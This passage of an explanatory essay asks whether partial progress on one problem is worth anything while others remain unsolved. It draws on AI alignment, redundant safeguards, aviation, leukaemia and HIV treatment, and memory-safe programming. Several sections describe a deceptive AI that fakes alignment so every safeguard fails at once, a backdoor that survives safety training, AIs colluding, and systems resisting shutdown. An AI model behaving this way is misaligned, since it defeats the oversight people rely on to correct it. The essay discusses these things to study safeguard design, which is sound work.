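At P = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, and at P = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the same small step in log-odds gains about 250 times as much in the middle of the curve. Doubling the odds is always a step of the same size in log-odds, but it looks very different in percentages:

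| Chance before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI, proposed measuring progress in log-odds of survival. On this scale, a project that doubles the odds earns one bit, whatever the odds were before. Yudkowsky described the aim as dying with dignity. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but calls the dignity framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that would still win the hand.

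Measuring progress in log-odds helps guard against dismissing a project because it barely raises the probability of success. Suppose the odds of success are 1 to 1,000 and ten projects each double them. The final odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about a 51% chance. The first project raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point and the last by almost 17 points, though both double the odds. If any one of the ten were removed, including the first, the final chance would be 34%, so dismissing the first project for its small initial gain would mean giving up 17 points.

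All of this assumes that the other nine projects happen. If they don't, the first project gained only a tenth of a point, and how little that is is hard to see in log-odds. A funder comparing alignment with malaria nets still needs the ordinary probability.

Uncertainty about P also affects how much one solution is worth. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that the chance of survival is one in a million, and 10% likely that it is 30%. Doubling the odds gains almost nothing in the first case and about 16 points in the second, for an average gain of about 1.6 points. Almost all of that gain comes from the possibility that the pessimistic view is wrong, which deserves 10% weight in a plan but no more.

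### Numbers nobody has

An obvious objection is that nobody can measure any of these probabilities. Nobody can watch a thousand civilisations try to align a superintelligence, the way engineers can test a missile part a thousand times. Even for ordinary machines, Vatn notes that Birnbaum's measure is hard to calculate, because in practice engineers can't write down how the system's reliability depends on its parts. Coral's million to one is a fictional expert's guess. If a researcher claims to have gained humanity half a bit of log-odds, nobody can check the claim, and the work might even have lowered the odds.

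The objection is right about the numbers, but some of the reasoning doesn't need them. Under the product rule, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 for any q above zero, so the difficulty of Y is not by itself a reason to favour work on Y. Deciding where the money should go is harder, because it requires at least a rough idea of what progress on each problem costs, and people who have worked on both can disagree widely about that.

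Multiplying guesses can also mislead, a problem Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His example was from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

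Yudkowsky's main complaint was that when people estimate the chance of each stage, they have to assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. People also overlook other possible routes to the same result and avoid extreme estimates, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look nearly impossible.

It's easy to make the same mistake with a list of unsolved alignment problems. If each of ten problems has a 50% chance of being solved, multiplying those chances gives about a one in a thousand chance of solving them all. But solving the first four would be some evidence that the rest were manageable. If the chance of solving each problem, given that the earlier ones were solved, is 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% for the first four and 90% for each of the other six, the chance of solving all ten is about 9%. The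 chances won't necessarily rise this way, since a solution to one problem may rest on assumptions that make the next one harder.

Some people thought "fallacy" was too strong a word. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he did use conditional probabilities, and that he left out other routes deliberately because they seemed much less likely. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Another defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming big and successful, and this would change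 most of the later estimates too. It is very hard to imagine such a surprise in advance and adjust every later number correctly.

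## Safeguards that back each other up, and failures they share

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several safeguards that back each other up, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, a family with two smoke alarms sleeps through a fire only if neither goes off.

The robot company could protect its customers' phones this way. It could train the robot in more varied houses, fit the recycling bin with a camera that checks each object before the lid opens, and ask the family to look through the bin before collection day. The family loses a phone only if the training, the camera and their own search all fail. Write $f_i$ for the chance that safeguard $i$ fails. If the failures are independent,

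$$P(\text{harm}) = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n$$

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, a phone on the floor has a one in a thousand chance of ending up at the recycling plant.

The chances of failure multiply here, whereas the chances of success multiply when every part is needed. Suppose the company has only the training and the camera. Each percentage point that better training takes off $f_1$ lowers the overall risk by $f_2$ points. That is 0.01 points if the camera misses one phone in a hundred, and 0.9 points if it misses nine in ten. So if a colleague points out that nobody has got the camera working, that is a reason to improve the training.

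The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this picture to AI and contrasts it with the older habit of looking for one technique reliable enough on its own. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of one in a hundred. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is one in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

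A critic who wants to dismiss an imperfect safeguard therefore has to show that it fails in the same conditions as the others, not just that it sometimes fails.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. In a common-cause failure, one condition makes several safeguards fail together. If the company trained the camera on pictures from the original training houses, where everything near a blue bin was a toy, the camera will approve the phone for the same reason the robot picked it up.

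Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Let Q be each safeguard's chance of failing, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group. The remaining failures are independent. The chance that two safeguards both fail is then about

$$[(1-\beta)Q]^2 + \beta Q$$

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this is 0.08² + 0.02, or about 0.026, where independence would give 0.01. The shared cause accounts for only a fifth of each safeguard's failures but for about three quarters of the joint ones. Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps:

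| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, with no shared failures | 0.010 |
| Two, with a fifth of failures shared | 0.026 |
| Three, with a fifth of failures shared | 0.021 |
| Ten, with a fifth of failures shared | 0.020 |
| Two, with a fifth of failures shared, plus one that fails half the time for unrelated reasons | 0.013 |

Ten of these safeguards leave a risk of one in fifty instead of one in ten billion. In the last row, a poor safeguard with unrelated faults reduces the risk more than eight better ones that share the old faults. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research on a technique that fails more often can still deserve priority if the technique fails in different conditions.

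The beta factor model is crude. It allows only for one component failing or the whole group failing, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) points out in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts. The NRC's own models of power plants are more detailed and can represent two out of three pumps failing together. But according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

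Safeguards that look different can still share a weakness. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had some feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by turbines. In 1998 the packing, which seals a pump, failed in both kinds. The NRC advises its analysts not to model such events explicitly, because there are so few records that the estimates would be very uncertain. Nobody has failure data for alignment techniques comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have, so any value of β for those techniques is a guess.

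Engineers can at least design safeguards to work independently. The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the routine control system (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques. Two are RLHF and a variant in which an AI, rather than people, supplies the ratings by following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, and their combined work is used to train a stronger helper. Representation engineering changes patterns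 inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique. One is that the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers won't use it. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. In the table, a cross means Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable, a dash means they did not, and a question mark means they were unsure.

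| Technique | Too costly | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deceptive alignment | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI ratings | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
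| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

They filled in the cells by argument, drawing on earlier research. For example, they judged RLHF safe from collusion because its ratings come from people. They judged debate vulnerable to extreme ability because gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans, and people might be no better at judging a superintelligence.

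The cheap techniques overlap most. AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, so a company that used all three would still have five weaknesses common to all of them. Dung and Mai attribute this to developers using all three to add feedback to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. A 2024 experiment they cite gives the worry some support. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoor could survive a combination of RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks.

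Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, unsafe generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. This may be difficult because they know of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and because debate assumes that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while representation engineering is applied afterwards. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are vulnerable to few of the failure modes but are expensive, so Dung and Mai think public projects are more likely than competing companies to pay for them.

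Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their table is easy to overinterpret. A cross means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with crosses in the same column might fail together 2% or 60% of the time. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which may have quite different weaknesses. Some cells are doubtful too. The table has no crosses for iterated amplification under deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai's text says that AIs working on separate sub-tasks may be prone to both. The similarity of the three feedback methods is more believable than any single cell, because it follows from how the methods work.

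### Programs that make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested independence more directly. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong about the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that versions fail independently, because people working separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

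For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the others were all right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

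Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. They wrote that their result meant the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works, and they suggested that using more versions might make up the difference.

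In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 produced programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, against about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the failures came from one mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big.

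Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which failed 10,469 times and caused more than half of all the failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group failed 419 times. The beta-factor model predicts this pattern, since redundancy removes independent failures and leaves the shared ones.

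Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of redundancy remains when programs share failures. They had twelve language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, write programs for 224 contest problems. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three programs voting and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted inputs. This is a bad sign for safety, because people most need backup in unusual conditions.

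The evidence on whether models share more failures as they improve is mixed. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, which did not cover the largest models, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and in which models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If that pattern is general, a company that uses one AI to check another will get less protection than it would expect from the checker's test scores.

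These percentages don't carry over directly to safeguards, because a vote among three programs goes wrong when two of them do, while three safeguards let harm through only when all three fail. No combination that Nogueira and colleagues tried beat their best single model, partly because weak programs can outvote a good one. Safeguards such as smoke alarms don't have this problem, since a weak alarm doesn't stop a good one from sounding.

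### The case for imperfect tools

Interpretability researchers try to understand AI systems by studying their internal workings. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think this was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can write whatever people want to read, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives up that view because interpretability tools miss things, so finding no deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect current research on either internals or behaviour to achieve that for superintelligence.

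Nanda concludes that interpretability is worth funding as one layer among several, whereas someone making the dismissal would conclude that it is useless. It can help even if it is no more accurate than the alternatives, as long as it provides some information and misses different things. Suppose reading a model's written reasoning misses one bad plan in ten. Adding an interpretability tool that misses half of all bad plans, for unrelated reasons, would cut this to one in twenty.

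In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called for "a portfolio of different things" and praised probes, simple tools for detecting a pattern in a model's internal activity. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods it could test on current models.

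How developers connect the layers also matters. Nanda suggests running cheap probes first and using a more expensive check when a probe raises an alarm. This saves money, but the expensive check can't back up the probe, because it isn't run on anything the probe misses. If each check independently misses one time in ten, this arrangement misses 19% of bad behaviour, compared with 1% if both checks examine everything and either can raise the alarm. However, running every check on everything also stops more harmless actions. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions will stop about 14% between them.

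AI companies have adopted the idea of defence in depth. Dung and Mai report that Google DeepMind explicitly appealed to it in the misuse section of its 2025 safety approach, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. But listing several layers doesn't show that they are independent. If a company trains its model, its reward model and its monitor on similar data, it gives all three a common cause of failure.

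### An adversary that looks for the holes

So far, this section has treated safeguard failures as chance events. A very capable AI with goals of its own could also cause them deliberately, by seeking out or creating conditions in which every safeguard fails at once. Deceptive alignment is a simple case. The system pretends to be aligned, and its good ratings, clean test results and quiet monitors would all come from that pretence, so ten such results would be hardly better evidence of alignment than one.

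In the beta-factor model, this means that both Q and β rise with the system's abilities, and tests on weaker systems may give no warning. Nanda accepts much of this. He is pessimistic about any kind of reliable safeguard against superintelligence, because it is very hard to predict how a system far smarter than its overseers would get round their plans.

The case for layering safeguards weakens as it becomes more likely that a system can defeat all of them at once. Suppose the chance of such a system is 5%, and that otherwise each safeguard independently fails one time in ten. The total risk is 14.5% with one safeguard, about 6% with two, and about 5% with ten. The second safeguard removes more than eight percentage points of risk, while the next eight together remove less than one. If the chance of such a system is 95% instead, going from one safeguard to ten lowers the risk only from 95.5%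 to 95%. People who disagree about layering may accept this arithmetic but start from different estimates of that chance.

Layers of safeguards might still deter a capable system. If it doesn't know which checks are running, each extra check makes trying to evade them riskier, and the system may decide not to try. Deterrence works less well against a system that can find out what its safeguards are. Nanda also values methods that will never work on superintelligence, because earlier systems could be dangerous too, and safe ones might help researchers find better methods.

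Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, and developers noticed in time, they could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely. A technique that nobody needs now could therefore become valuable later. Dung and Mai also argue that if the failures of the available techniques turn out to be highly correlated, companies should be more cautious about developing and releasing potentially catastrophic systems. Caution matters even more if the correlation grows as systems become more capable, because safeguards that have worked on every system so far could all fail on the next one.

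## The same argument about flight, medicine and software

It is hard to check whether a particular dismissal is right, because nobody yet knows which alignment problems researchers will solve. In aviation, medicine and computer security, people also dismissed a solution to one problem because another remained unsolved. Those fields have longer histories, so it is now fairly clear how much the solutions were worth, and sometimes the critics had a point.

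### Wings, engines and steering

Two years before he and his brother Orville flew, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that the difficulties of building a flying machine were of three kinds: making wings to hold it up, powering it, and balancing and steering it in the air (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901). He thought the first two were "already to a certain extent solved" (quoted in *The Wright Brothers*). People could build wings that would carry a machine and its pilot, and engines light enough to drive them. Nobody could yet balance and steer, and Wright expected the age of flying machines to arrive once somebody could.

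Wright pointed out the remaining problem only to explain what the brothers were working on. Their plan relied on other people's progress with wings and engines.

Engineers of the previous generation had worried about a different Y. Octave Chanute, who introduced the talk, recalled that the few engineers who looked into flight soon decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. In the mid-1880s the lightest steam engine, built for ships, weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Chanute doesn't record anyone arguing that research on wings was worthless, but he describes engineers avoiding the subject, which had much the same effect. Otto Lilienthal studied wings anyway, by jumping off hills near Berlin in gliders, until a crash killed him in 1896. Meanwhile, engines became several times lighter, and the Wrights could use Lilienthal's measurements.

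Wright had been too optimistic when he told the engineers how much was already solved. The brothers' 1901 glider had lifted much less than the published figures predicted, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. They also had to work out how to design a propeller. The earlier work on wings had still given them somewhere to start.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had meanwhile made great progress on power. His unmanned steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896. For a full-size version, the Aerodrome, Langley and his assistant Charles Manly built a petrol engine that weighed 125 pounds and produced 53 horsepower, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, or less than 2.5 pounds per horsepower. Manly tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903,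 and landed in the river both times. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* describes the result as "a remarkable engine and a plane that wouldn't fly". Nine days after Manly's second attempt, the Wrights flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower.

The evidence about the crashes suggests that Langley's failure wasn't a case of solving power but neglecting control. Langley and Manly blamed the catapult that launched the machine. Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* describes how Langley's successor, Charles Walcott, planned to rebuild the machine in 1914 to test this explanation. The rebuild might also have helped to break the Wrights' patent. The rebuilt machine made some short hops after many alterations, and the Smithsonian didn't withdraw its claims for the original until 1942.

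Engineers have since attributed the collapse more to the structure. A 1955 textbook suggested that the wings suffered torsional divergence, in which the airflow twists a wing and the twist increases the lift, which twists the wing further until it breaks. NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 also thought that a lack of stiffness, especially against twisting, probably caused the collapse.

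The Aerodrome never stayed up long enough to test its steering. It probably failed because of its wings, and an even better engine would not have helped. The claim that X has no value until somebody solves Y was therefore true of extra engine power in that machine, but false of Langley's research as a whole. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says the Wrights were encouraged that someone of Langley's reputation had flown models, which helped persuade them that flight was possible.

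### Remissions that didn't last

In the 1940s acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, killed almost every child who had it, usually within months. In 1948 Sidney Farber and colleagues in Boston reported treating 16 children with aminopterin, a drug that interferes with folic acid, a vitamin cells need to divide. Ten improved, and some went into remission, meaning that doctors could no longer find signs of the disease, but the leukaemia came back. Here X was a drug that produced remissions, and Y was preventing relapse.

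Farber's paper stressed that the remissions were temporary and the drug was toxic, and it ruled out any talk of a cure. Some doctors went further and thought it kinder to let the children die in peace. Vincent DeVita, who joined the US National Cancer Institute in 1963, later recalled that colleagues elsewhere thought it close to insane to talk of curing cancer with drugs. These critics had reason for their views, since single drugs cured practically nobody and the children suffered from the side effects.

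At the National Cancer Institute, Emil Frei and Emil Freireich worked on combining drugs. Prednisone or vincristine alone produced complete remission in roughly half of children, and the two together did so in 85% to 90%. If the drugs had failed independently of each other, about 75% of children would have gone into remission. In the early 1960s they tried four drugs at once. Remissions grew longer, and a few children never relapsed.

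Then more and more children relapsed in the brain and spinal cord. Most of the drugs barely reach the nervous system from the blood, so leukaemia cells could survive there while the rest of the body seemed clear. Doctors had seen leukaemia in the nervous system before, but it had mattered less because most children died first of the disease elsewhere in the body. As better drugs kept children alive longer, it became one of the main obstacles to a cure.

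Donald Pinkel, at St Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, decided to treat the nervous system before any relapse appeared there. In a study that began in 1967, his team gave 35 children a combination of drugs, irradiated their heads, and injected another drug into the fluid around the spinal cord. About half of the children were cured. The radiation caused lasting harm, including learning difficulties, and doctors later replaced most of it with more intensive drug treatment. Doctors in rich countries now cure about 90% of children with the disease.

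Stopping work on aminopterin in 1948 would have been a mistake, even though the drug was not sufficient, as Farber said, and was nearly worthless as a cure until doctors could prevent relapse. Without drugs that produced remissions, doctors would have had no remissions to prolong, and no reason to treat the nervous systems of children who would soon die anyway.

### One drug against HIV, and three

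HIV is a better example for people who think that a partial solution can do harm. The first drug against it, zidovudine (AZT), greatly reduced deaths among very sick patients. When researchers stopped a trial ahead of schedule in 1986, 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking zidovudine.

By 1989 researchers were finding resistant virus in people who had taken zidovudine for six months or more. In the Concorde trial, half of 1,749 infected people without symptoms started the drug at once, and the other half started only when they became ill. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial detected no benefit from starting early with zidovudine alone.

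A rough calculation shows why three drugs can succeed where one fails. HIV makes frequent errors when it copies its genes, and an infected person may produce ten billion new virus particles a day. Suppose that resistance to each drug requires one particular error, which happens once in 30,000 copies. Then about 330,000 of each day's new particles can resist any given drug. If the errors are independent, about 11 a day can resist two drugs, and a particle that can resist all three appears only about once in seven years. (Real resistance is messier. Some drugs fail only after several errors, and one error can defeat several related drugs.)

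The order of treatment matters too. If a patient takes one drug first, it kills the vulnerable virus and leaves the resistant virus to multiply. By the time the patient starts a second drug, most of the virus can already resist the first.

A trial led by Roy Gulick, published in 1997, compared these approaches in 97 people who had already taken zidovudine. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre of blood in 28 of 31 people taking indinavir, zidovudine and lamivudine together, 12 of 28 taking only indinavir, and none of the 30 taking only zidovudine and lamivudine. Everyone then received all three drugs. At 100 weeks, 78% of those who had started the three together were still below 500 copies, compared with 30% to 45% of those who had added the missing drugs later. In a larger trial of 1,156 people, also published in 1997, 6% of those on three drugs developed AIDS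 or died, compared with 11% of those on two.

So a partial solution could do harm while the rest of the problem remained unsolved, because incomplete treatment let HIV become resistant to drugs that patients would need later. Zidovudine was still useful. It kept dying patients alive in the 1980s, and it was one of the three drugs in the successful combination. The sensible conclusion from the trials was to save single-drug treatment for people who couldn't wait, and to keep looking for drugs to combine with zidovudine.

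### If cancer disappeared

Cancer statistics also provide the most respectable support for dismissing partial progress, because people saved by a cure would still die of something else. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated*, called this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. Cancer then caused nearly 18% of American deaths, about 350,000 a year. One extreme view is that a cure would permanently cut mortality by that share, and the other is that it would merely give people "the opportunity to die of heart disease".

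Keyfitz calls the claim that a cure would make no difference "plainly too strong a statement", because the effect depends on how soon the people it saves would die of other things. Eliminating tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth lengthened life appreciably, because the people saved were young. Cancer mostly kills older people. For American men at 1964 death rates, eliminating it would have added 2.265 years to life expectancy, or about 3%. This is an upper limit, because Keyfitz had to assume that people saved from cancer would be as healthy as others their age, and they are probably frailer.

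An easy way to see why the number is so small is to start from the fact that an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Cutting the risk by 18% at every age is then like making everyone about 2.3 years younger:

$$8 \times \log_2\frac{1}{1-0.18} \approx 2.3$$

This doesn't account for how cancer's share of deaths varies with age, so its close match with Keyfitz's figure is partly luck. A cure would also give the people who need it much more than the average gain. If about 18% of people would otherwise die of cancer, an average gain of 2.265 years across everyone is about 13 years for each person saved.

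The calculation changes when cures accumulate. Imagine a population in which the risk of dying stays the same throughout life. Each year cancer kills a fraction 0.004 of people, heart disease another 0.004, and accidents 0.002. With a constant death rate, expected life is 1 divided by the rate:

$$\frac{1}{0.004+0.004+0.002} = 100 \text{ years}$$

Curing cancer lowers the death rate to 0.006 and raises expected life from 100 years to 167. Curing heart disease as well leaves only accidents, at 0.002, and raises it to 500. If people judge each cure separately against the original death rate, each seems to add about 67 years, or 133 for the pair, but together they add 400. The same cancer cure adds more years once heart disease is cured because the people it saves face fewer other causes of death.

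Real death rates rise steeply with age, which makes this effect much smaller without removing it. Here are the gains if cancer and heart disease each cause 40% of deaths at every age:

| | Constant risk | Risk that doubles every eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained by curing cancer | 67 | about 6 |
| Further years gained by then curing heart disease | 333 | about 13 |

Keyfitz found that diminishing returns had dominated in practice. In 1930, cutting all death rates by 1% would have raised American men's life expectancy by 0.33%. By 1964, the same cut would have raised it by only 0.21%, because the easy gains against infections had already been made and the remaining diseases strike close together in old age. But the gain from a 1% cut in cancer deaths alone rose from 0.019% to 0.030%. This may be partly because fewer men were dying of other things first, though cancer had also become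 a more common cause of death.

People who cite the Taeuber paradox are right that a cancer cure would add only a few years to the average life, and this is a fair argument about priorities. Keyfitz suggested comparing research projects by how much life each would add for the same money, and noted that if cancer and heart disease both result from ageing cells, the right target may be ageing itself. But it would be wrong to say that those few years don't count, or that a cancer cure would still add so few once doctors can treat heart disease too.

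### Safer programming languages

Software engineers are having a version of this argument now. The languages C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. Attackers can exploit these mistakes, known as memory-safety bugs, to run their own code. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these bugs, but they don't prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission to open a file. In this case, X is memory safety and Y is every other kind of error.

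In November 2022 the US National Security Agency advised organisations to consider moving away from C and C++. Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, objected the next month in *A call to action* (2022). He complained that the agency used "safe" to mean only memory safety, which left out about a dozen other ways to violate safety or security. He also thought that added rules and checking tools could make C++ much safer. Herb Sutter, who chaired the C++ standards committee, argues similarly in *C++ Safety, In Context* (2024), but he calls memory-safe languages "wonderful", adding that they "just aren't a silver bullet". He points out that one of the most damaging recent flaws, in the widely used logging tool Log4j, was in code written in Java, which is a memory-safe language.

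Some evidence supports them. In *Rust Won't Save Us*, the security researcher Hanley (2024) examined 41 critical flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, all added to a US government list since the start of 2023. Memory-safety bugs accounted for about 20%. Nearly half came from programs that let anyone who could reach the program use dangerous functions. Hanley still says Rust will help, under the heading "Rust Won't Save Us, But It Will Help Us".

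Google's Android phone system is the best test of how much it helps. The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, and mostly left old code alone. These are the results that Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
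| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The fall coincided with other improvements, such as better testing of old code, and Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. However, other projects had adopted many of the same tools without a similar fall.

In 2022, a critic could have pointed out that the total number of reported vulnerabilities had stayed at around 20 a month, so logic errors seemed to have replaced the vulnerabilities that had been prevented. Google's figures imply that vulnerabilities of other kinds roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, from about 70 a year to about 150. Some of the increase may be because the code was growing, or because bug hunters had turned to the kinds that remained. Attackers also adapt, and Sutter says they go after "the slowest animal in the herd".

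But a simple count treats all vulnerabilities as equally bad. In 2022 memory-safety bugs made up 36% of the total and 86% of those with the highest severity rating. Over the preceding few years, they had accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were confirmed to have used. A logic error typically gives away one particular kind of information, whereas a memory-safety bug can hand over everything a program has access to. So phones became safer even while the total stayed level. (Hanley's much lower share comes largely from network equipment and web software, where other mistakes are more common.)

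Old code was another Y. Most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and rewriting it all would have cost a fortune. Google argues that this matters less than it seems, because people gradually find and fix the bugs in old code. If a bug survives for λ years on average, the share left after t years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

If the bugs last 2.5 years on average, about 14% of them remain after five years. Five-year-old code therefore has about a seventh as many bugs per line as new code, so making only the new code safe removes most of the danger.

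In 2025 the Android team caught a memory-safety bug in its own Rust code just before release. Jeff Vander Stoep expected readers to ask, "If Rust can have memory safety vulnerabilities, then what's the point?" He answered that one such bug in roughly five million lines is a rate of 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single bug is very rough, and some bugs in the newer code may still be undiscovered, but the difference is very large. If the bug had been released, a safeguard that puts protected gaps around some blocks of memory would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Vander Stoep also reports a benefit that had little to do with security, which is that developers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++.

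Rust's memory-safety guarantee is imperfect. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team using AI tools found memory-safety bugs in Rust's core libraries, some of which ordinary "safe" code could trigger. Android also still needs many security fixes. Its November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). That is about ten times the monthly rate of 2022, but the total doesn't show how many were memory-safety bugs.

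Sutter's position seems about right for a problem like this. He argues that C++ doesn't need to eliminate every memory-safety bug, because the recommended languages haven't done so either and attackers have other ways in. He would aim for a 98% reduction, since removing the last 2% would mean giving up compatibility with existing code.

### An armoured car between two park benches

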